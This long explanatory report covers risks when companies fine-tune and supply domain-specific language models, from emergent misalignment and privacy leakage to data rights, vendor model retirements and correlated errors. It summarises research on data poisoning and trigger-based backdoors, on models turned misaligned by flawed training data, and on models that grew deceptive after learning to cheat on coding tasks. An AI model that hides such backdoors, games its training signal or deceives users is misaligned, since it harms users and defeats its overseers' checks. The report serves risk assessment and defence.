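A model that has lost its refusals is too willing to help with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is different, because the model offers harmful ideas to people who asked for nothing harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 coding tasks. The training answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

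*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on the assistant giving such code to someone who had not asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether bad advice would do the same. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers caused misalignment in every field, and training it on the correct ones did not. One version, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle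 mistakes had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse, so the misalignment cannot simply be a loss of refusals.

Wang and colleagues think that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Malicious characters typically give bad advice, so training can lower the loss on wrong answers by making the model more like these characters in general. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is fairly strong evidence for this explanation.

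The effect does not require a large model. According to Wang and colleagues, follow-up work by Turner and colleagues in 2025 found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. The training sets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when each of these sets was mixed half and half with ordinary chat, five of the six models trained showed almost no misalignment. The sixth, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, had a misalignment rate of 18%, plus or minus 8 points.

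### What this means for a company with flawed records

Every company's archive contains mistakes, but few archives resemble these training sets, in which every answer was deliberately wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. A support archive in which 2% of the replies contain an honest error would be far below both levels. When the researchers trained models on ordinary text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

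The risk is greater if the errors are concentrated and consistent. For example, a bank might train a model on transcripts from a period when its staff pushed unsuitable loans. Most of the transcripts could be fine, but in one part of them the assistant's role would consistently be to give customers harmful advice.

Mixing such data with good data may hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the training code, 22% were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes were dangerous, and all the dangerous ones were for fish dishes. The model seemed normal until questions mentioned fishing or the sea. On some of those questions, up to 9% of its answers were misaligned.

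This is a particular problem for a domain-specific model, because its customers will mostly send it prompts that resemble its training data. A general safety test will probably contain few such prompts, so the model could pass the test and still misbehave in the product.

Reinforcement learning brings a related risk, because a faulty scoring program can reward bad answers even if the company's documents are accurate. OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned when Wang and colleagues trained it with a scoring program that favoured incorrect advice. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

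### Poisoned training data

Training data is poisoned if someone has tampered with it to change what the model learns. The result is often a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to give models of every size tested a backdoor that made them write gibberish. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough at any size. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training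 data, which would make large models hard to poison.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data. The backdoor in these experiments made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. In their pretraining experiments, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly.

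A company that collects public text for continued pretraining therefore can't rely on the size of its dataset to protect against poisoning. Attackers could also get poisoned text into a private archive, since customers and other outsiders write many of the emails and support tickets in it. Still, the experiments assume that the poisoned documents reach the training set, and a company's filters might remove some of them. Nobody has shown that the same number of poisoned documents would be enough to affect much larger models or to produce subtler behaviour.

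Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make data poisoning more effective. In a harmless demonstration, they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that the same model had written while instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt mentioned the name Michael. The model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 clean lists whose prompts mentioned other names or none, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

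If every patient with a rash took the same two drugs, a doctor can't tell which one caused it. If other patients took only the first drug and got no rash, the second is the likely cause. Similarly, the clean lists gave the model evidence that number lists alone do not go with German, which left the name as the likely cause.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though it was weaker. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that permitted cheating. When the trained model received that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before any training. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the figure rose to 15.7%. A company that checked the suspicious examples by training a model on them alone would have seen very little wrong.

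These were small models and the researchers constructed the data, so it is too early to say how often this happens in practice. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. In the German experiment, general instructions did not produce the effect. But a company's own records are often alike in form and differ mainly in which office or supplier they came from, so they could provide a similar contrast. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and labels that identify the source before combining datasets, but they have not tested this.

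### Defences during training

The simplest defence is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding more of them soon stopped helping. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the original 5.5%. The usual drawback of such training is that the model may start refusing harmless requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this side effect alongside the loss of refusals.

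A company can also limit how far the parameters move by using a lower learning rate or a small LoRA adapter, but the model will probably learn less about the domain. In Thomson Reuters' experiments, gentler training protected general abilities but taught the model less law. Small changes can still make a model unsafe. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, on a single matrix.

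Filtering works only if the filter can detect the problem. Qi and colleagues gave three moderation tools 100 plainly harmful instructions, and the best tool flagged 17. GPT-4, given a detailed policy, flagged all 100. Much better filters exist now, but no filter for harmful content can prevent the damage caused by training on harmless data. Checking the model's internal activity may be a more sensitive way to detect incorrect data. The pattern that Wang and colleagues linked to malicious characters grew stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests found any misaligned answers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates how to trace harmful answers back to the training examples responsible, which a company could then remove.

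### Repairs, retesting and filters after training

A little further training can sometimes repair a misaligned model, but the repair may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. It then gave almost no misaligned answers on their test. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the insecure code.

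Chhabra and colleagues instead repaired refusals without further training, by taking the refusal signal from the original chat model and strengthening it in the tuned model's weights. In the finance version of Gemma 2, the share of harmful finance requests answered fell from 72% to 7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.3 percentage points, compared with averages of 7.5 to 94 points for the other methods they tried. The repair also lowered the model's score on one reading test from 91% to 86%. In the finance version of Llama 2, the share of harmful finance requests answered fell only from 8.5% to 7.0%.

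A company should retest safety after every training run, because even harmless data can change the result. The tests need to include harmful requests from the company's own field, which may not exist yet. Chhabra and colleagues had a language model write 2,000 candidates each for law and finance, then filtered them by hand to 201 for law and 142 for finance. The tests should also use the product's real prompts and document formats, since those are the most likely to bring out behaviour that a standard test misses. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 1,100 questions, its true rate of unsafe answers to questions of that kind could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms.

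Separate filters can check what goes into the model and what comes out, and training the main model does not change them. Li and colleagues tested filters on their 1,100 dangerous questions and on 1,000 harmless clinical ones. Llama Guard 3, a small model from Meta, blocked 98.6% of the dangerous questions and 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked 46.0% and 0.2%, respectively.

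If a medical service received 10,000 questions a day and 10 were dangerous, Llama Guard would block nearly all 10, along with about 740 harmless ones. OpenAI's filter would block 4 or 5 of the dangerous questions and about 20 harmless ones.

Blocking a dangerous question can also keep someone from getting help they need. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually refused such questions in a useful way, such as by directing the person to a doctor, and scored 96 out of 100 for safe helpfulness. Adding Llama Guard to filter the questions reduced unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the helpfulness score fell to 1.3. The filter removed far more help than harm for this model, which already refused well, but the balance would be quite different for UltraMedical.

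Narrow training can improve a filter. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained to spot breaches of financial rules. In the paper's own tests, this model scored 89 for recognising money laundering and illegal finance, compared with 81 for the far larger Qwen3.5-397B. Its score on general safety tests rose from 79 to 81. Filters built for general safety scored up to 87 on those tests, so a bank would probably want both kinds.

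## Can a model leak its training data, and who controls what it learned?

A model can leak parts of its training data, and the risk is greatest when a company fine-tunes it repeatedly on a small private dataset. The company may also lack full rights to that data. Customers, patients, business partners and publishers may object to its use, and their data is hard to remove once the model is trained.

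### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a passage if its parameters store the passage itself, not only patterns it shares with other text. Nobody can read this directly from the parameters, so researchers test for extraction, which means checking whether the model reproduces training text when prompted. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, use a common version of the test. They give the model 12 to 20 tokens of a training example and count the next 20 as memorised if the model's most likely continuation matches them exactly.

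A match is not always evidence of memorisation. A model may complete a stock phrase that appears in thousands of documents, or copy words already in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues for running the same test on comparable text that the model never trained on.

Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, but that can still do harm. If a clinic trains a model only on its addiction patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that the person was a patient. Models that don't generate text carry this risk too. A property predictor cannot output a molecule's structure, but its predictions may be unusually accurate for the molecules it trained on, which could help a competitor work out what a company has tested.

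### How much fine-tuned models give away

Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned several models on at most 5,000 examples, with up to eight passes over the data. Llama 3 8B memorised 18.0% of the tested passages and the 70B version memorised 25.7%. Medical phrases were among the most often memorised and financial phrases among the least, probably because medical text repeats wording more often.

A model trained on hospital records could leak private details about patients. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 records and deliberately left the identifying details in. In 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 of these details, including 901 names. A hospital would normally remove such details before training, but its software might miss some. When the researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped with the records,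 they found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of drug or alcohol use.

How much a model leaks depends heavily on how much of a record an outsider already has. A fine-tuned medical version of Llama 3 reproduced a run of 30 tokens in 4.6% of cases when given 50 tokens of a record, and in 30.5% when given 500. Before it had trained on the records, the same model did so in 8.8% of cases with 500 tokens, presumably by completing stock phrases or copying from the prompt, so not all of the 30.5% is leakage.

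Continued pretraining can also make a model memorise text. When Li and colleagues prompted the medical model Meditron-7B with text from clinical guidelines, it reproduced 30-token runs in 10.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for its base model. Much of this was harmless, since 192 of the 400 guideline passages they checked by hand were standard disclaimers. On full research articles, the two models hardly differed (0.25% and 0.18%).

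Membership inference works much better than extraction on some fine-tuned models. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compared the probabilities that a fine-tuned model and its base model gave to the same text. The table gives the share of training records they identified on a set of news articles, while wrongly flagging 1% of other records:

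| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

These are old models, but the difference between the two training methods is large. LoRA changes far fewer parameters, which leaves less room to store individual records. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) also found LoRA highly resistant to extraction. But the protection depends on the data. On a different set of news articles, Ilić and colleagues identified 46.7% of the records used to train Llama 2 with LoRA.

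As with security alerts, an attack with a 99% detection rate can still produce many false identifications. Suppose an attacker tests a million people, 10,000 of whom are in the training data. At the rates for fully fine-tuned Llama 2, the attacker would correctly identify 9,900 people and wrongly flag another 9,900. A stricter threshold lowered the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and still found 98.1% of the training records, which would mean 9,810 correct identifications and 990 wrong ones.

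### Why repetition and small datasets raise the risk

Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text's exact tokens. If a model gives each token in a 20-token passage a probability of 50%, its chance of producing the whole passage is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). At 90% per token the chance is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. A few more passes over the same text can therefore make the model likely to reproduce a passage it would almost never have produced before.

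Repetition may come from several training passes or from duplicates in the data, such as an email that every later reply quotes in full. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier work that found more memorisation with repeated examples, larger models and longer prompts. Small datasets add to the problem because each record is a larger share of the training data, and developers often train on them several times. In a smaller experiment on GPT-2-XL, Ilić and colleagues identified 54.1% of training records after one pass and 90.2% after three. They note that such tests often fail on large models' original pretraining data, where each record is one of billions.

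Stopping training early reduces memorisation, but a model may memorise records before it reaches its best performance. In the hospital experiment, diagnostic accuracy peaked after seven passes through the data, when the model was already reproducing 7.5% of the tested passages. Three more passes raised this to 11.6% and made the diagnoses worse. Slack and Al Moubayed instead added a penalty to the loss when the model became much more confident than the original model about particular sequences of words. For Llama 3 8B, this cut memorisation from 18.0% to 5.4% and reduced task performance by about 4.5%.

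### What changes when outsiders can use the model

Employees who use an in-house model may already have permission to see the records behind it, but a vendor's customers do not, and they can query the model as often as they like. If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of bringing out a memorised passage each time it is run, the chance of getting the passage at least once is 63% over 1,000 attempts and 99% over 5,000. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns that tests that look only at a model's most likely answer therefore miss a great deal of extraction.

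Access rules are also harder to enforce on training data than on retrieved documents. With retrieval, software can check whether a user may see a document before passing it to the model. Once a company has trained a model on the document, every user queries the same parameters, so the company has to rely on refusals or filters to keep the document private.

A vendor that hosts its model can limit queries, hide token probabilities and block answers that match its training text. It can also withdraw the model if it discovers a leak. None of this works once customers have downloaded the weights. If the vendor started from an open-weight model, an attacker can also download that base model and compare the two models, as Ilić and colleagues did.

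Further training by customers can also expose text that a model memorised earlier. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public service brought out pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Further training doesn't reliably erase memorised text either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on new medical tasks and found an overlap of up to 87% between the passages it had memorised before and after.

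### What differential privacy guarantees, and what it costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. It works by adding random noise during training, so the same data could produce many different models. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset without one person's data. For every set S of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

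Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy. The number δ is a very small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails.

At ε = 1, ignoring δ, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.72. If a model has a 1% chance of revealing some fact without the person's data, including the data could raise the chance to at most 2.72%. At ε = 0.1, the limit would be 1.11%. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, so the inequality gives no useful limit in this example, although real attacks may be much less successful than it allows.

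The same calculation applies to membership inference. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can correctly identify at most about 2.72% of the people in the training data, compared with 99.0% for fully fine-tuned Llama 2.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) introduced the usual training method, which calculates the change that each example would make to the parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds noise to the total. The shrinking and the noise both discard information. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu et al., 2021) measured the resulting drop in score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a small model by current standards, scored 90.2% without differential privacy and 87.8% at ε = 6.7.

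Training a whole model privately reduces its usefulness more. Google did this in 2025 with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model with ε of at most 2, and judged it about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The loss is also likely to be large for rare cases, which often matter most to a fraud team or a drug chemist, because the method prevents a few records from having a large effect on the model.

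A buyer should also ask what unit of data the guarantee covers. VaultGemma's covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many documents gets weaker protection. If a bank protected each payment at ε = 1, a customer with 920 payments would have a guarantee of ε = 920, which is effectively no protection. To protect customers, the bank would need to treat each one's whole history as a single record.

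### Why federated learning can still leak data

The model updates that companies share in federated learning depend on their private data and can reveal some of it. In the simplest models, each weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies, so an update based on a single molecule is almost a scaled copy of the molecule's numerical description. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, reconstructed images and text from the updates of more complicated networks. Averaging over thousands of examples makes reconstruction much harder, so in a programme such as Lilly's TuneLab, a company with little data is at greater risk than one with a lot.

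Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Suppose three companies want to add the numbers 5, 2 and 4 without revealing them. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 30, A and C choose 8, and B and C choose 5, they send:

- A: 5 + 30 + 8 = 43
- B: 2 − 30 + 5 = −23
- C: 4 − 8 − 5 = −9

The coordinator adds these and gets 11, the correct total, because the secret numbers cancel out. In practice, software does this for every parameter.

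If only two companies take part, the method can't keep their updates private from each other, because either can subtract its own update from the total. It also hides poisoned updates from the coordinator. It protects only the updates, so the finished model may still have memorised a member's data. Limiting that memorisation requires differential privacy, which makes the model less accurate.

### Who may train on customers' and partners' data

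CrowdStrike's use of customer telemetry to train SafeMind depends largely on its contracts. Its standard terms have for years described its platform as crowdsourced, meaning data from each customer helps protect the others. The terms let CrowdStrike use the data to develop its products, as long as it does not identify the customer to other customers. They also exclude much machine-generated data from the definition of the customer's confidential information.

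Product development probably includes training a model. But a customer who shared telemetry to keep intruders out may not have expected CrowdStrike to use it to train an offensive model for a paid service. The company could also breach its own terms if a model memorised and revealed customer data, such as server names. European data protection law accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary. That justification seems stronger for a model that detects attacks than for one that carries them out.

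Bank customers usually have less say. Many US banks use a standard privacy notice designed by federal regulators, which lists the reasons a bank may share personal information, such as processing transactions or marketing, and which kinds of sharing customers can limit. Because the notice deals with sharing, it gives customers no way to opt out of having their transactions used to train the bank's in-house model. It is less clear whether a bank that supplies such a model to another company is sharing customers' information, and this may depend on how much the model has memorised.

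In the EU, a bank needs a legal basis to train a model on payment data and must check that this new purpose is compatible with the one for which it collected the data. Some payments reveal a person's health or religion, and stricter rules apply to that data.

Drug companies can negotiate how their data is used. Agreements with research partners often limit the use of results to the joint project, so training a model on them for other customers would need further permission. A company that joins a programme such as TuneLab should also ask what happens to its contribution if it leaves, because the shared model will still reflect data from earlier rounds. Its contract would need to cover the model as well as the data.

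In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its privacy policy to allow AI training on data it already held.

### Why deleting one record is so hard

A database stores a record in a known place, but training spreads a record's influence across many parameters. Each training step also starts from the result of the previous one, so removing a record would change every later step. The only sure way to remove its influence is to train again without it. Thomson Reuters' final run cost just under $450,000, so repeating it every month to honour deletion requests would cost up to $5.4 million a year.

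Some methods try to make a model forget data with less computation than retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. This is awkward for language models because they benefit from learning from all the data together. Other methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted text. But as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* points out, failing to extract text from a model does not prove that the model retains none of it.

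Planning for deletion works better. A company can keep each customer's data in a separate LoRA adapter and delete it when the customer leaves. It can also put documents it will likely need to delete in a retrieval collection instead of the training data.

The FTC has sometimes required companies that obtained data improperly to delete the whole model built from it. In 2021 the agency settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition that the company sold to other businesses. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models as well as some of the data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. Under a 2023 settlement with the FTC, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its face-recognition system and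 any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

All three cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could impose this remedy over a company's objection. None involved a large language model, but Everalbum is still a close parallel for a model vendor because other businesses were paying for technology built on the disputed data. European regulators may also order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model, according to a 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board.

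### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The leading US case on training a rival product concerns Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI search engine for lawyers. The search engine answered questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. To train it, Ross paid a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with good and bad answers. The memo writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law by Thomson Reuters' editors.

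Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and won the main copyright issues in a Delaware court in 2025. The Third Circuit appeals court upheld that decision on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. She also rejected Ross's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. It advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

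The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes, few compared with the 25,000 memos, so a vendor can lose such a case over a small part of its training data. Ross lost even though its product generated no text and returned only passages from judicial opinions. Preventing a model from reproducing its training data is therefore not a complete defence, because the company may have done the copying while preparing that data.

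Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the principle that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force, since Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language and aim to keep each headnote to 800 characters or fewer. But the trial judge had counted only headnotes where the memo was much closer to the headnote than to the court's opinion.

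It is unclear how far the decision extends to generative models. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group that represents copyright owners, argues that the decision threatens developers of these models. In 2025, however, two federal judges in California accepted fair-use defences for training language models on books. A developer could reply to Madigan that a general model has many uses and does not simply replace the works it trained on. This argument would be harder to make for a company that trained a legal, financial or medical model on a competitor's database and then sold it to the competitor's customers.

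Ross asked all the Third Circuit's judges to reconsider, and the court refused on December 2, 2026, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). Ross, which stopped operating in 2021, plans to appeal to the Supreme Court and normally has 90 days to file. The Supreme Court takes only a small fraction of the cases it receives. If it declines this one, the Third Circuit's ruling will stand, and the Delaware court can decide the remaining claims.

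## What can go wrong when a company supplies its model to others?

When a company uses its own model in-house, employees who notice a mistake can usually talk to the people who trained the model, and the company can examine the training data, change the model or stop using it. Most of a vendor's customers cannot see the training data, some do not know which base model the vendor started from, and the vendor decides when the model changes. A fault that would have affected one company can also reach thousands of customers on the same day.

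### When the vendor stops maintaining a model

A model can become less accurate after a vendor supplies it, because its parameters stay the same while its field changes. Attackers adopt new techniques, chemists turn to new families of molecules, and criminals abandon frauds that banks have learned to block. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model catches 90% of fraud at launch, and every month criminals replace 3% of the methods it recognises with methods it misses. It would catch 62% of fraud after a year (0.9 × 0.97¹²) and 43% after two years. Customers therefore need the vendor to keep training the model.

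Vendors do not always continue that training. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, released a general model called DBRX in March 2024. In its launch announcement, published by TDWI (2024), Databricks promised that companies would no longer have to depend on a "small handful of closed models". Thirteen months later, it withdrew DBRX from its pay-per-use and fine-tuning services, according to Microsoft (2025), which offers Databricks on its Azure cloud. Customers who had reserved computing capacity could use the model until December 2025.

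Under Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, customers get three or six months' notice before a model is retired, depending on the service, and their requests fail after the retirement date. The suggested replacement for pay-per-use customers was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Companies that had fine-tuned DBRX could reuse their training examples but had to train and test again, because an adapter trained for one base model does not work with another.

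The policy presents retirements as a way to keep offering the most advanced models, whereas Forrester attributes the end of DBRX to high costs. Databricks chief executive Ali Ghodsi later said the company had spent about $20 million on computing for DBRX, according to Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI*. Only $4 million of this paid for the run that produced the model, and most of the rest went on idle machines, smaller trial runs and beginners' mistakes. Microsoft's catalogue page *databricks-dbrx-base* still offers the parameters, so a customer with suitable hardware could keep running DBRX, but the model would get no further improvements.

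ServiceNow, whose software manages office work such as IT support, is a less clear-cut case. Forrester says the company recently stopped updating its own model in favour of other suppliers' models, but ServiceNow's documents describe a more gradual change. The text model it released in August 2024 was a version of the open-weight Mixtral model, fine-tuned partly on data from ServiceNow's platform. The latest model described as the company's own fine-tuned version in its *Now LLM Service updates* dates from May 2025. Five months later, ServiceNow released the "ServiceNow Large Language Model v2.0", which it says is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with no extra training.

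ServiceNow was still developing a model family called Apriel in 2025, and it has not announced that it is giving up its own models. In *Flexible by design*, Sigler (2026) describes the company's strategy as managing a portfolio of open-weight and leading commercial models, and promises that ServiceNow will keep hosting open-weight ones.

Customers therefore kept a working service but had limited control over the models it used. Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, told them in October 2025 that they could not return to the previous models after upgrading, although skills they had built themselves would stay on the old version. ServiceNow also introduced a "long term stable" option in December 2025, according to its *June 11 2026 Now Assist Suite release notes* (2026). ServiceNow's *Now Assist release notes* said the option would give "longer model stability windows for regulated industries", but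 the company stopped offering it in June 2026.

Replacing an old model can still be good for customers. Sigler argues that they should benefit from better models without having to manage each change, and a customer tied to a 2024 model would have missed a lot of progress. According to Fortune (2026), ServiceNow keeps its private data in a separate layer on top of its partners' models. It can therefore switch models without losing the data. This approach is less useful for a transaction model or a property predictor, because most of what such a model has learned from private data is in its parameters.

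### The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million Windows computers worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. No language model was involved. The company's engineers had written the faulty detection rules, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such rules as "separate and distinct" from the AI in its software. But vendors now use language models to write detection rules, and a bad rule written by a model can spread just as quickly.

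CrowdStrike's monitoring software, called a sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there can crash the whole computer. Engineers can send the sensor new rules without changing its code. In February 2024 the company added a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no trouble at first because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's automated tests also used a wildcard in that field.

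The July 19 update contained two new rules, one of which set a real condition for the 21st value. CrowdStrike's checking software approved that rule because engineers had built the software assuming that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the 21st value did not exist, so the sensor read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed could not start properly to receive the correction. It took ten days for about 99% of Windows sensors to come back online.

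CrowdStrike had not released these rules in stages. If it had sent them to 1% of the affected computers and waited for crash reports, about 80,000 machines would have failed instead of eight million. It now sends new rules to larger and larger groups, checks for problems between steps, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. The sensor now checks the list's length before reading from it, and tests cover real conditions in every field. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the code.

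Using models to write rules increases the risk of a serious fault because a vendor can produce so many rules. If each rule had a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a serious fault that tests missed, a vendor releasing 100 rules a year would have a 0.1% chance of at least one. At 100,000 rules a year, the chance would be 63%. The harness that NVIDIA and CrowdStrike tested runs each new rule against a recorded attack, but the rule type behind the outage had also passed its tests, and several rules of that type had already worked on customers' computers. A more ordinary failure would be a rule that mistakes a legitimate program for malware and blocks it at thousands of companies.

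CrowdStrike's new safeguards should work equally well on rules written by a model, and the model could also write many more test cases than engineers have time for. Montenegro (2026), in *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, reports that the company is redesigning its sensor to rely less on kernel code, although much of that work is still in private preview. However, if CrowdStrike stages a release by testing a rule on a small group for a day, everyone else goes without the rule's protection for that day. A vendor that advertises defence at machine speed will be under pressure to shorten this delay.

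### Errors that many customers share

Suppose ten banks each have a fraud detector that misses a new kind of fraud with a probability of 1%. If the detectors fail independently, the probability that all ten miss it is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is effectively zero. If all ten banks buy the same model, the probability is 1%. Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with setting it out formally in 2021.

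Most real groups of models fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of N models, the group is worth about this many independent ones:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation (ρ) between AI agents that answered 50 forecasting questions. Agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, which made ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents trading in a market were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The margin of error on the group's score was 5.2 points, so the group was not clearly worse than the single agent, but it was no better either.

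Buying from different vendors reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer. For 71 models on questions with four options, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. For 349 models on a harder set, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. On the harder set, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company by about 7. More accurate models were also more likely to share mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. Ten banks using leading models from ten vendors would therefore probably share more mistakes than if their models erred independently.

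Shared errors can also harm individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so error may not explain the whole difference. But a borrower whom a widely used credit model wrongly rates as risky could be turned down by every lender that uses it.

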